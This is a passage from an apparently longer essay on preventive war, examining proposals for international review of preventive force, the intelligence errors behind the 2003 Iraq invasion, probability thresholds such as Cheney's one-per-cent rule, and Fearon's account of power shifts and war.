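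Deliberation also takes time, and Buchanan and Keohane concede that waiting brings better information but can make action more difficult. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was much harder to stop. Doyle exempts true emergencies, such as hijackers flying a radioactive bomb towards a city, when the president may shoot down the plane without consulting anyone. For slower dangers, there is usually time for weeks of argument, but a public debate also warns the target, and Israel could hardly have bombed Osirak by surprise after a public hearing.

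### Evidence that others cannot see

Governments often will not reveal how they learned something, because the source may be someone the target state would kill. They could instead show the material to a few reviewers with security clearance, or tell inspectors where to look without telling them why. A state that cannot let anyone check its claim in either way would have to give up preventive force under this procedure, sometimes even when the claim is true.

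Reviewers would also depend on the proposer for much of their evidence, and a government that wants a war will select the evidence that best supports it. People checking an AI steward's warning would face the same problem if only the steward had gathered the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane partly address this by holding opponents accountable too, since a state that may be penalised for a wrong vote has a reason to gather its own intelligence. After an invasion the reviewers can visit the suspected sites, though the occupying army controls the roads, the documents and the prisoners.

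Even with full access, they could establish only whether the weapons existed, not whether the enemy would have used them. Luban said nobody can find that out once a preventive war has begun. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Lee doubts for a related reason that permission from an international body would help enough. A ban on striking first is clear, whereas any rule with exceptions requires judgments that are controversial and open to bias, whoever makes them. That seems right, but an outside body is at least less likely to share the attacker's particular fears.

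### Binding a superpower

Escrow deals with a state that refuses to pay, but it doesn't help when a state refuses to join the scheme at all. Banta reports that the political theorist Richard Tuck doubts any such body could restrain powerful states without becoming something like a world sovereign. Luban broadly sympathises with the scheme but points out that the institutions do not exist and may not for a long time.

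Buchanan replies that powerful states have reasons to accept limits because they want credibility and allies. The funding of the two wars against Iraq provides some evidence for this. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries covered about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 war, which the Council had approved. In the first months after the 2003 invasion, the United States was paying over 80 per cent itself. At those shares, it would pay at least four times as much for a war of the same cost. But the Bush administration went ahead without the Council's approval, so the saving was not enough to restrain a government that wanted the war badly.

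### Wars that pass the test

Outside approval does not determine who may be killed. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of Doyle's proposals but objects that Doyle's four standards leave out liability to attack. In a long war against a country with conscription, its high-school pupils will predictably be fighting within a few years, yet nobody may attack them now. Likewise, a forecast that soldiers will one day take part in an unjust attack cannot make them liable, however many governments endorse it. Only a choice of their own, such as enlisting, could make them liable.

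Banta raises a different problem. He argues that the occupation would have gone badly even if the war had met the conditions, with Iraq really having WMD and ties to terrorists, many democracies approving the invasion, and the United States accepting a review. By a common rule of thumb, securing a country after a war takes 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or some 500,000 for about 25 million Iraqis. The United States never had 200,000 there. If it had announced a force of 500,000 beforehand, Iraqis would have suspected conquest, but with fewer troops it could not stop the looting. The procedure also would not have stopped American officials from disbanding the Iraqi army, which put about 400,000 men out of work.

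Buchanan and Keohane could answer that a state expecting a review of proportionality would plan its occupation more carefully, and that other countries would share the burden. Banta considers that help but doubts it would have arrived in time. Nobody can test his imagined war, and his argument applies mainly to overthrowing governments, since a single raid on a weapons store needs no occupation. But he cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths, most of them from the aftermath of the invasion, and a council that had checked only whether the weapons were real would not have foreseen those deaths.

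## How the intelligence on Iraq's weapons went wrong

In 2002 most critics of the planned war agreed with its supporters that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence agencies set out the evidence for this belief that October in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a joint assessment in which agencies can register dissent. Senators on the intelligence committee had requested it in September, during the debate about military action. The committee later noted, in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, that the agencies had never before devoted an estimate to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies usually spend several months on an estimate, but they finished this one in about three weeks.

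The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows how confident the agencies were in their main conclusions. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its programmes. They had moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. But they had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The agencies were therefore least sure about what Iraq would do, although the case for a preventive war depends on that as well as on what weapons Iraq had.

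After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian specialists, searched for the weapons. Its first leader, David Kay, announced in January 2004 that the group had found no stockpiles, and his successor, Charles Duelfer, confirmed this in its main report that September. The most detailed account of the intelligence agencies' mistakes is *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a report by a presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge.

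### The aluminium tubes

As late as December 2000, the agencies saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to revive its nuclear programme. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium-alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. In the estimate, most agencies called Iraq's purchases "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its programme.

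Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser, and had told inspectors in 1996 which tubes it used for the casing. The new tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and added that Iraq was buying far too many tubes, far too openly, for a secret bomb programme.

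The CIA was reassured by the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. But Robb and Silberman found that the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea in September 2002, reasoning that the information was unnecessary because the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the purchase's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube with looser specifications.

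All the agencies agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuges, which made the CIA's case look stronger than it was. The tubes were so poorly suited to this use that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and no country seeking its first bomb had ever run close to that many.

The Energy Department still voted with the majority on the nuclear programme as a whole, based on other evidence such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and its supposed search for uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached its conclusion without the tubes. Each rejected a main part of the other's reasoning, but readers of the estimate saw two agencies in agreement. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the conclusion, because it found the evidence inadequate.

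By March 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had spent more than three months in Iraq. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme and no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. The Iraq Survey Group agreed and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group also had to explain why Iraq had sought better tubes abroad while accepting cruder home-made ones for its rockets. It attributed this mostly to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers working under a boss who demanded quick results had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate.

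### Uranium from Niger

The agencies also wrote in the estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium from Africa. They left this out of their main conclusions because they could not confirm that Iraq had obtained any, and the State Department's bureau called the claim "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 tons of uranium that the IAEA checked once a year, so the alleged attempt to get more mattered mainly as a sign of what Saddam intended.

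The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger rested largely on three reports from a foreign intelligence service, one of which gave the supposed text of an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask about it, and what he heard could be cited both for and against the claim. A former prime minister of Niger told him that he knew of no such contract, but recalled an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to expand commercial relations. The former prime minister took this to mean uranium sales and let the matter drop.

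In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents about a purported sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them at once. The CIA did not examine them for months, and still had not done so when President Bush referred to Iraq's search for African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The IAEA immediately recognized the documents as forgeries, one of which included the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

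The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a record of one offer, from a Ugandan businessman, which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had turned down because of the sanctions. The British government never withdrew its own claim. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service who reviewed British intelligence in 2004, thought the claim well-founded because it relied on other reports about the 1999 visit and not on the forgeries. Even if Iraqi officials did ask about uranium in 1999, that would not show that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme at the time.

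### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In the late 1990s US intelligence agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they had high confidence that it did, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. They wrote that Iraq had mobile laboratories that could match its entire earlier production within three to six months. Their main conclusions recorded no dissent on this point.

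The change was largely due to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he said, and the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball claimed that he had worked on the laboratories and had been present at an accident that killed twelve people. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him, and the Pentagon's officers did not try to check his story. They regarded themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide what to believe.

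There were several warnings about Curveball. An American officer who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said he could not meet Americans partly because he spoke no English. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. According to a senior CIA officer, a German official told the officer over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up.

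That December the CIA held a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. One officer argued that nobody had vetted him. A weapons analyst answered that his reports were detailed, technically sound and supported by other information. The officer replied that the supporting information showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that anyone had made weapons there. The objection was good, but the analyst knew the case better and won the argument.

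Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days at the CIA in early 2003 removing doubtful material from his speech to the Security Council, but the speech he gave on 5 February still included Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories. The Robb-Silberman commission could not establish exactly who had warned whom, because George Tenet and his deputy denied hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached the deputy, but found no evidence that anyone at the top of the CIA had told Powell about them.

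UN inspectors searched for the laboratories and found vehicles for testing food and containers of seed-processing equipment. They also visited the site with the wall. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for biological and chemical weapons, reported on 7 March that they had seen no evidence of forbidden activity. After the war, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year the project supposedly began, and had been abroad at the time of the accident. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that two suspicious trailers soldiers had found were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

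### Chemical stocks and tanker trucks

The agencies had earlier judged that Iraq could quickly restart production of chemical weapons. They now wrote that it had done so, and that it probably had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year". No agency dissented in the main conclusions. Analysts inferred the new production mostly from satellite photographs.

1. From March 2002, satellites photographed a distinctive kind of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots.
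2. Iraq had used these trucks to support chemical weapons in the 1980s and in 1991, so they were probably doing so again.
3. There were so many of them that Iraq must already have distributed the weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, it must have resumed production within the past year.

Each of the three inferences was plausible, but the uncertainty grows with every step. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming the one before it was right, the chance that the conclusion was right would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical weapons, but they did not explain in their main conclusions how much depended on identifying the trucks correctly, even though such trucks can also carry water or stand by in case of fire.

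Analysts also thought that the traffic was increasing, but some of them did not know that the United States had greatly expanded its satellite photography of Baghdad and suspect sites in March 2002. If a truck is at a depot one day in ten, pictures taken on ten days will show it about once, and pictures taken on thirty days will show it about three times, even though the truck is there no more often than before.

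Analysts estimated the size of Iraq's suspected stockpile mainly from gaps in its accounts and from how much it could produce. In 1998 inspectors saw an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it claimed. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that the difference was about 6,500 bombs, which would have held some 1,000 tonnes of agent. Inspectors were right to pursue this discrepancy, but the missing bombs could have been hidden, destroyed without a record, or miscounted during a long war.

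Reports from human sources were poor. One source described a castor-oil factory that could make sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans can yield ricin, a different poison, but not sarin. Analysts knew this, but instead of discounting the report, they took it to mean the factory could make both poisons.

By March 2003 the inspectors had found a small number of empty chemical warheads and no stocks of chemical agent. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. All the chemical munitions the group recovered dated from before the 1991 war. When American analysts looked again at one of the most suspicious depots, they decided that the trucks there had been used for ordinary maintenance and supply.

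### Drones

The agencies also thought that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft, "probably intended" to spread biological agents. Iraq had tried to turn jets into such weapons before the 1991 war, but only one human source had reported that the new, much smaller aircraft had the same purpose. The head of Air Force intelligence, whose service had expertise in aircraft, dissented. He thought the new aircraft were mainly for reconnaissance. An analyst later explained that most agencies hardly discussed this possibility because the estimate was about WMD, so they had covered only the uses that involved WMD.

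The agencies also warned that Iraq's drones could threaten the United States itself if brought close enough. The evidence of such a plan was an Iraqi buyer's order for mapping software covering the fifty states. The buyer claimed that he had simply ordered what was on offer with some autopilots. A CIA analyst first thought he was lying, then found an older version of the seller's website that supported his story. Several analysts wanted to tone down the warning, but Tenet heard of their concern only after the agencies had finished their final meeting, and he left the passage unchanged. Bush repeated the warning in a speech on 7 October. By early March 2003, the CIA was telling Congress that the software purchase might have been accidental.

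Inspectors had by then found a drone that Iraq had failed to declare and were still examining it. They had not linked it to chemical or biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the Air Force that the drones were meant for reconnaissance. Iraq had lost many senior officers on helicopter reconnaissance during its war with Iran and wanted an uncrewed aircraft to do the job.

The agencies were right on one important point, that Iraq was building missiles that could fly further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed. In March 2003 the inspectors were supervising the destruction of some of these missiles. Outsiders can measure a missile's range, but they have to infer the purpose of a drone or a tube.

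### Why the mistakes pointed the same way

Nearly all of these mistakes made Iraq look more dangerous than it was, which one would not expect if they had been independent. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or not supported by the underlying reports. The Robb-Silberman commission largely agreed, and traced the pattern to an assumption analysts no longer questioned.

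Before the 1991 war, the agencies expected Iraq to need until the late 1990s to build a nuclear weapon, but inspectors found after the war that it had been much closer. The agencies had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, and in 1995 it admitted to making more than 30,000. These errors made it reasonable to suspect that Saddam was hiding something. But in 2002, analysts were so anxious not to be fooled again that they treated this suspicion almost as a finding. Butler saw the same tendency in London, where officials overreacted to earlier errors and worst-case estimates became the accepted view.

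Many analysts then required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. The CIA's nuclear specialists told Robb and Silberman that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that the programme was dormant. Several sources reported before the war that Iraq had no WMD. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. When searches found nothing, analysts concluded that the weapons were well hidden, and they called Iraq's innocent explanation for the tubes a cover story.

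If a theory explains every possible result, no result is evidence for it. An empty warehouse is evidence of concealment only if warehouses are more likely to be empty when there are weapons than when there are none. Normally they are less likely to be.

The reports also appeared to confirm one another more than they did. The agencies cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but three of the four had provided only one report each. The Pentagon's intelligence service had declared one of these three a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and both the estimate and Powell's speech used it. If each report triples the odds that a claim is true, two independent reports turn even odds into nine to one, but a second report from the same person may add nothing, leaving the odds at three to one. Foreign agencies also shared reports without identifying their sources, so one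 agency could mistake another's report from the same source for independent confirmation.

Mistakes about one type of weapon also led to mistakes about another. Some of the CIA's chemical weapons analysts had begun to think that Iraq did not have much of a programme. Curveball's stories about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding those was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

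Many of the agencies' doubts disappeared before they reached policymakers. The agencies admitted on page 13 of the estimate that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but only after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. The president's daily briefing, with its short articles and striking headlines, conveyed even less of the doubt. Analysts had also leaned towards the worst case, without telling their readers, because American troops might soon face the weapons.

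The public received a still more confident version. In the secret estimate, the agencies wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes and judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of them. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the agencies published the same month, omitted that admission and stated as fact that "Baghdad hides large portions" of its efforts.

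### Why Saddam acted as if he had something to hide

In 1991 Saddam declared only part of his arsenal because he expected the inspections to be brief and ineffective. When they proved thorough, he had much of the rest secretly destroyed that summer. The Iraqis kept no adequate record of the destruction, so they later had no good way to prove that the weapons were gone. In 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled the country, and Iraq released a mass of documents that it had concealed. Iraq was now being more honest, but it had also revealed how much it had been lying.

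According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam needed to persuade the UN that he had disarmed, so that it would lift the sanctions, but he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. He therefore cooperated in the hope of sanctions relief, while obstructing enough to leave some doubt about whether he had disarmed. He also hoped to resume at least some of the programmes once the sanctions were gone, so he kept scientists and equipment that would help.

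Even Saddam's generals were surprised when he finally told them, in late 2002, that Iraq had no WMD. Some still expected such weapons to appear, because he had assured them that if the Americans invaded, they need only hold out for a week before he would "take over". Crawford had warned that a frightened government may misread a rival that is hiding a deterrent, but Saddam was hiding that he no longer had one. His bluff may have helped against Iran, but it gave the United States a reason to attack.

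### Who was to blame

Robb and Silberman could not answer this question fully because the White House had limited their commission to the performance of the intelligence agencies, with no authority to examine what policymakers did with the intelligence. In *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (2014), Colby and Baker defend the commission's independence. They note that Silberman threatened to resign if officials would not show it the president's daily briefings, and the officials gave way. Baker had been the commission's general counsel. The main difficulty, however, was the limited mandate, which would have kept even a fully independent commission from reaching conclusions about policymakers.

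The commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgments. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that three Democratic senators had claimed officials repeatedly asked analysts to revise their work. Ellen Laipson, a former vice-chairman of the council that produces the estimates, thought the commission had asked too narrow a question. In *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she pointed out that analysts are rewarded for working well with officials, and that these officials openly disdained views they disliked. Analysts can adjust their judgments to such pressures without being ordered to.

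One of the commission's own interviews supports her. The Energy Department's analyst denied there had been any pressure, but admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Still, political pressure cannot explain the belief that Iraq had weapons. American analysts held it before Bush took office, and so did the intelligence services of several countries that opposed the war. Pressure better explains why the agencies became so certain and were reluctant to reconsider.

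In 2008 the Senate intelligence committee compared the administration's public statements with the intelligence available at the time. It found that intelligence from the agencies generally supported the statements about Iraq's weapons, but that officials often left out disagreements and doubts. It also found that the intelligence did not support their suggestions that Saddam had a partnership with al-Qaeda or was prepared to give terrorists WMD. A year earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had concluded that a policy office there acted inappropriately, though not illegally, when it circulated its own more alarming assessments of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda.

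The committee's findings about terrorism are important because the administration needed a link between Iraq and terrorism to explain why it could not rely on deterrence. Officials had more cautious intelligence about that link but chose to say something else. The order of events also counts against the idea that bad intelligence led them into war. Vice-President Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had WMD, more than a month before the estimate existed. Paul Pillar, who had coordinated the agencies' work on the Middle East, argued in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence mainly to justify a decision it had already made.

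In Britain, Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he criticised the government for publishing a dossier in September 2002 that went to the outer limits of the intelligence without warning readers how thin it was. The official inquiry under Sir John Chilcot went further in 2016. Tony Blair had written in his foreword to the dossier that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that it had not, and that Britain's senior intelligence committee should have told Blair so. He also found that neither intelligence officials nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons left.

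The agencies were responsible for much of what they got wrong, but Bush and Blair were to blame for treating an estimate as a certainty when deciding whether to start a war. The two leaders could have asked which claims depended on a single source and what would have changed the analysts' minds.

### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979 for the agency itself, thought the inquiries expected too much of good methods. He argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that analysts had believed in the weapons largely because nothing else seemed to explain Saddam's behaviour so well. He thought careful analysts would have been less confident and would have admitted how little direct evidence they had, but would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes.

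Robb and Silberman partly agree. They criticise the agencies for producing no analysis in twelve years that considered whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, but doubt that one would have changed the conclusion. Anyone who had correctly guessed his motives in 2002 would have had to explain why he was enduring ruinous sanctions over weapons he did not have, something even his generals had not worked out.

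Jervis's argument is weaker for nuclear weapons. Anyone with the specifications could have determined whether the aluminium tubes fitted the Nasser rocket. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department relied on other evidence, which was thin and included the story about Niger. Better analysis would probably have brought the agencies close to the State Department's view that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons but the evidence did not show a serious effort to get them.

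Jervis is more convincing on chemical and biological weapons. But without Curveball and the tanker trucks, the agencies would have returned roughly to their view in 2000, that Iraq had probably kept some old weapons and could make more, though nobody had seen it doing so. That view would still have been wrong, and it would have been a much weaker argument for war, because the case for preventive war depends on the danger getting worse.

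Jervis's claim is also mainly about what analysts could have concluded before the inspectors returned in late November 2002. By mid-March, the inspectors had carried out hundreds of inspections. They had followed intelligence agencies' tips to dozens of sites and found no WMD at any of them. Let *p* be the probability that Iraq had hidden stocks before counting the inspection results, and *d* the probability that inspectors would have found some by then if Iraq had them. If the inspectors found none, the probability that Iraq had hidden stocks falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

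Silberman later described the agencies as about 90 per cent certain. If *d* was 50 per cent, the failure to find anything should have lowered that to about 82 per cent. A more careful analyst who started at 70 per cent would have come down to about 54 per cent. If *d* was 80 per cent, the same analyst would have come down to about 32 per cent and concluded that Iraq probably had no stocks. But an analyst who thought Iraq could hide its weapons from any inspector would have put *d* near zero and learned almost nothing. So even if the agencies' best guess in October was reasonable, as Jervis thought, their overconfidence made them slower to change their minds when new evidence arrived.

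Nobody knows the value of *d*. It was probably high for a nuclear programme, which needs large plants and specialised equipment, and much lower for canisters of anthrax or a few hundred shells in a country the size of Iraq. The Arms Control Association notes that the inspectors still could not account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons. The inspections had therefore given good reason to reject the nuclear claim and some reason to doubt the others.

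The agencies did not update their estimate to reflect this. In January 2003 they repeated their figure of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. The Chilcot inquiry later found that Britain had not properly reassessed its intelligence either. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors would need months, not weeks or years, to finish their main disarmament tasks if Iraq cooperated. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

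## How certain an attacker must be, and what earlier strikes achieved

The evidence Bush and Blair had in March 2003 left real doubt about Iraq's weapons, whatever they said in public. Governments that consider striking first are nearly always unsure of the threat, so they need some idea of how likely it must be before they act.

In the calculation applied earlier to the Bush doctrine, a war is worth fighting only if the probability of the feared attack, *p*, exceeds the cost of the war, *C*, divided by the harm the attack would do, *H*. If the war has only a chance *s* of preventing the attack, *p* must exceed *C*/(*sH*).

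If a war would kill 100,000 people and the attack it is meant to prevent would kill a million, the attack must be more than 10 per cent likely for the war to reduce expected deaths, assuming the war is certain to prevent it. That threshold rises to 20 per cent if the war has only an even chance of working.

The probability of attack often combines several uncertainties. Barnes and Stoll imagine a 60 per cent chance that a state is developing WMD and a 30 per cent chance that it would use them against American interests once it had them, which makes the chance of both 18 per cent. A war with a 50 per cent chance of success would then fall just short of the threshold, even though the weapons programme probably exists.

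Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, defended preventive war with a similar calculation in December 2004. The blog Crooked Timber quoted his example in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004). An enemy has a 50 per cent chance of attacking later and would do damage of 100, so the expected damage is 50. Extra defences costing 15 would cut the expected damage to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike costs 5 and eliminates the danger, so Posner considered it justified. He thought stopping Hitler in 1936, when German troops reoccupied the Rhineland, was such a case.

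The case for striking depends heavily on the strike being low-cost and certain to work. If the strike had a one-in-three chance of starting a long war that cost 100, its expected cost would be about 37, and the defences would be the better choice. In *Preventive War*, Posner (2004) conceded that the likelihood and size of a future threat are hard to gauge, as Iraq had shown, but did not think this a compelling objection.

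The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *Consequentialism for beginners*, replied that people predictably overestimate how malign foreigners are and how competent they are themselves, so they set *p* and *s* too high and *C* too low. He would therefore follow a rule against such wars even when the estimates seem to favour one. He added that an invasion of Germany in 1936 could easily have failed. The philosopher Eve Garrard objected in the comments that overconfidence also affects decisions not to fight, as in Rwanda. That is true, but a preventive attacker usually needs more to go right, since it has to win the war and then control what follows.

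### The one-per-cent rule

As the possible harm grows, the probability needed to justify a strike falls towards zero. If a war would kill 100,000 people and has an even chance of preventing an attack that would kill 20 million, the attack needs to be only 1 per cent likely to justify the war. If the attack would kill two billion, a probability of one in ten thousand is enough.

The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a rule of this kind to Vice-President Cheney. In November 2001 George Tenet briefed Cheney about a meeting between al-Qaeda's leaders and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held in Kandahar shortly before the September 11 attacks. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* reports that Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event". In the passage Suskind read aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney says that if there is a 1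 per cent chance that the scientists are helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

Cheney was talking about al-Qaeda, and the claim that his rule shaped American policy for years afterwards comes from Suskind. Taken literally, the rule goes far beyond the calculation above. On that calculation, a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 20 million people amounts to 200,000 expected deaths, so a government could justify a response that caused up to that many deaths. Under the rule, the government would treat the attack as certain and could justify a response that caused up to 20 million.

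The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discussed the one-per-cent rule in his review of Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the London Review of Books (2008). Sunstein's main objection is that the rule ignores the downsides of the response, including the new dangers it creates, which he calls "substitute risks". Waldron applies this objection to Iraq, where the invaders acted on the chance that Saddam would arm terrorists, but brought about a civil war and tied down troops they would have needed for the next one-per-cent threat.

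Cheney's rule gives no guidance when every option carries a small chance of disaster. If Iraq had possessed WMD, there would surely have been at least a 1 per cent chance that looters would sell some to terrorists after the government fell. By Cheney's standard, the United States would then have had reason to treat disaster as certain whether or not it invaded.

Multiplying the probability of an attack by its harm also works poorly for absurd threats. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quoted a parody of Posner that put the probability of an attack by moon men at 5 in a billion and the harm at human extinction. With about 6.4 billion people alive at the time, that comes to 32 expected deaths, which would hardly justify invading the moon. But someone who also counts all the people who might live in the future can make the harm as large as they like, and then almost any probability above zero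 would justify an invasion.

There is still a case for taking a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack very seriously. Such a chance easily justifies measures well short of war, because *C* is then small. For example, Pakistan detained and questioned one of the scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, and this did not require a war.

### When a warning is probably false

Catastrophic attacks are rare, so most warnings from even a good warning system will be false. Suppose a government watches 1,000 situations in which someone might be preparing such an attack, and 20 of them are real threats. If its agencies detect 90 per cent of the real threats and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the harmless cases, they will issue 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Any given warning would then have a little over a 15 per cent chance of being right.

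Detecting more of the real threats hardly makes warnings more reliable. If the agencies caught 99 per cent of them, a warning would still be right only about 17 per cent of the time, but if they instead cut false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it would be right about 65 per cent of the time. If a government accepts weaker evidence after a surprise attack, as Crawford feared, it will catch a few more real threats but get many more false alarms. A government that followed the one-per-cent rule would not need a warning to attack, because the initial 2 per cent probability of a real threat would already exceed its threshold.

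More reports can make a difference, but only if they are independent. Suppose the government receives three reports, each five times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not. If the probability of a real threat was 2 per cent before the reports, the starting odds were 2 to 98.

- If the reports are independent, the government multiplies the odds by 5 three times, or by 125. The probability rises to about 72 per cent.
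- If all three come from one informant and the second and third add nothing, it should multiply by 5 only once. The probability rises to about 9 per cent.

If a war needed a probability of at least 20 per cent to be justified, it would look clearly justified in one case and clearly unjustified in the other. The government may not know which case it is in, just as the Americans didn't know when several reports seemed to support Curveball.

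All these calculations start from an assumed probability, such as 2 per cent, and nobody knows the right figure. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments about uncertainty in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method reliably predicts wars. There have been too few nuclear attacks to estimate their probability from past frequency, as insurers do with house fires.

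Better intelligence would solve only part of the problem. In 2006 Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote *Striking First* for the US Air Force. They distinguish not knowing what an enemy has decided from not knowing what it will decide later. A spy may be able to report that a general has ordered an attack tomorrow, but not what a ruler who hasn't made up his mind will do with a bomb in ten years. Someone considering preventive force therefore faces a kind of uncertainty that hardly matters in preemption.

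Extra information can even make matters worse. In the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA book on how analysts reason, a former senior official warns that analysts too often fit new information into their existing model when they should use it to question the model. ASPI, an Australian research institute, describes an experiment from the book in which horse-racing experts grew more confident as they received more data, but their predictions did not improve. Such experts would be more likely to reach any level of confidence required for action after reading more reports, even if the reports contained nothing useful.

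### Why a shift in power tempts states to strike

Even a government that doubts it will be attacked may want to fight before a rival becomes stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two states might fail to make a deal that would avoid such a war, even though both know war is wasteful.

Suppose two states dispute an oil field worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so after costs it can expect 60 from a war, and its rival can expect 20. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 is better for both than fighting. But the rival is building a nuclear weapon, and once it has one, the stronger state's chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent. The stronger state could then expect only 10 from a war, so the rival could demand up to 90.

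The rival may promise today that it will always leave the stronger state 65, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it has the weapon. The stronger state can get 60 from a war now and perhaps little more than 10 later, so it attacks. Robert Powell generalised this argument in 2006, showing that the danger is greatest when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with what fighting would destroy, because the rising state then cannot offer enough in advance to make up for what the other will lose.

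A state that acquires nuclear weapons can shift the balance of power almost overnight. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive attack when they cross an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. For this reason, American leaders debated in 1994 whether to strike North Korea's nuclear facilities.

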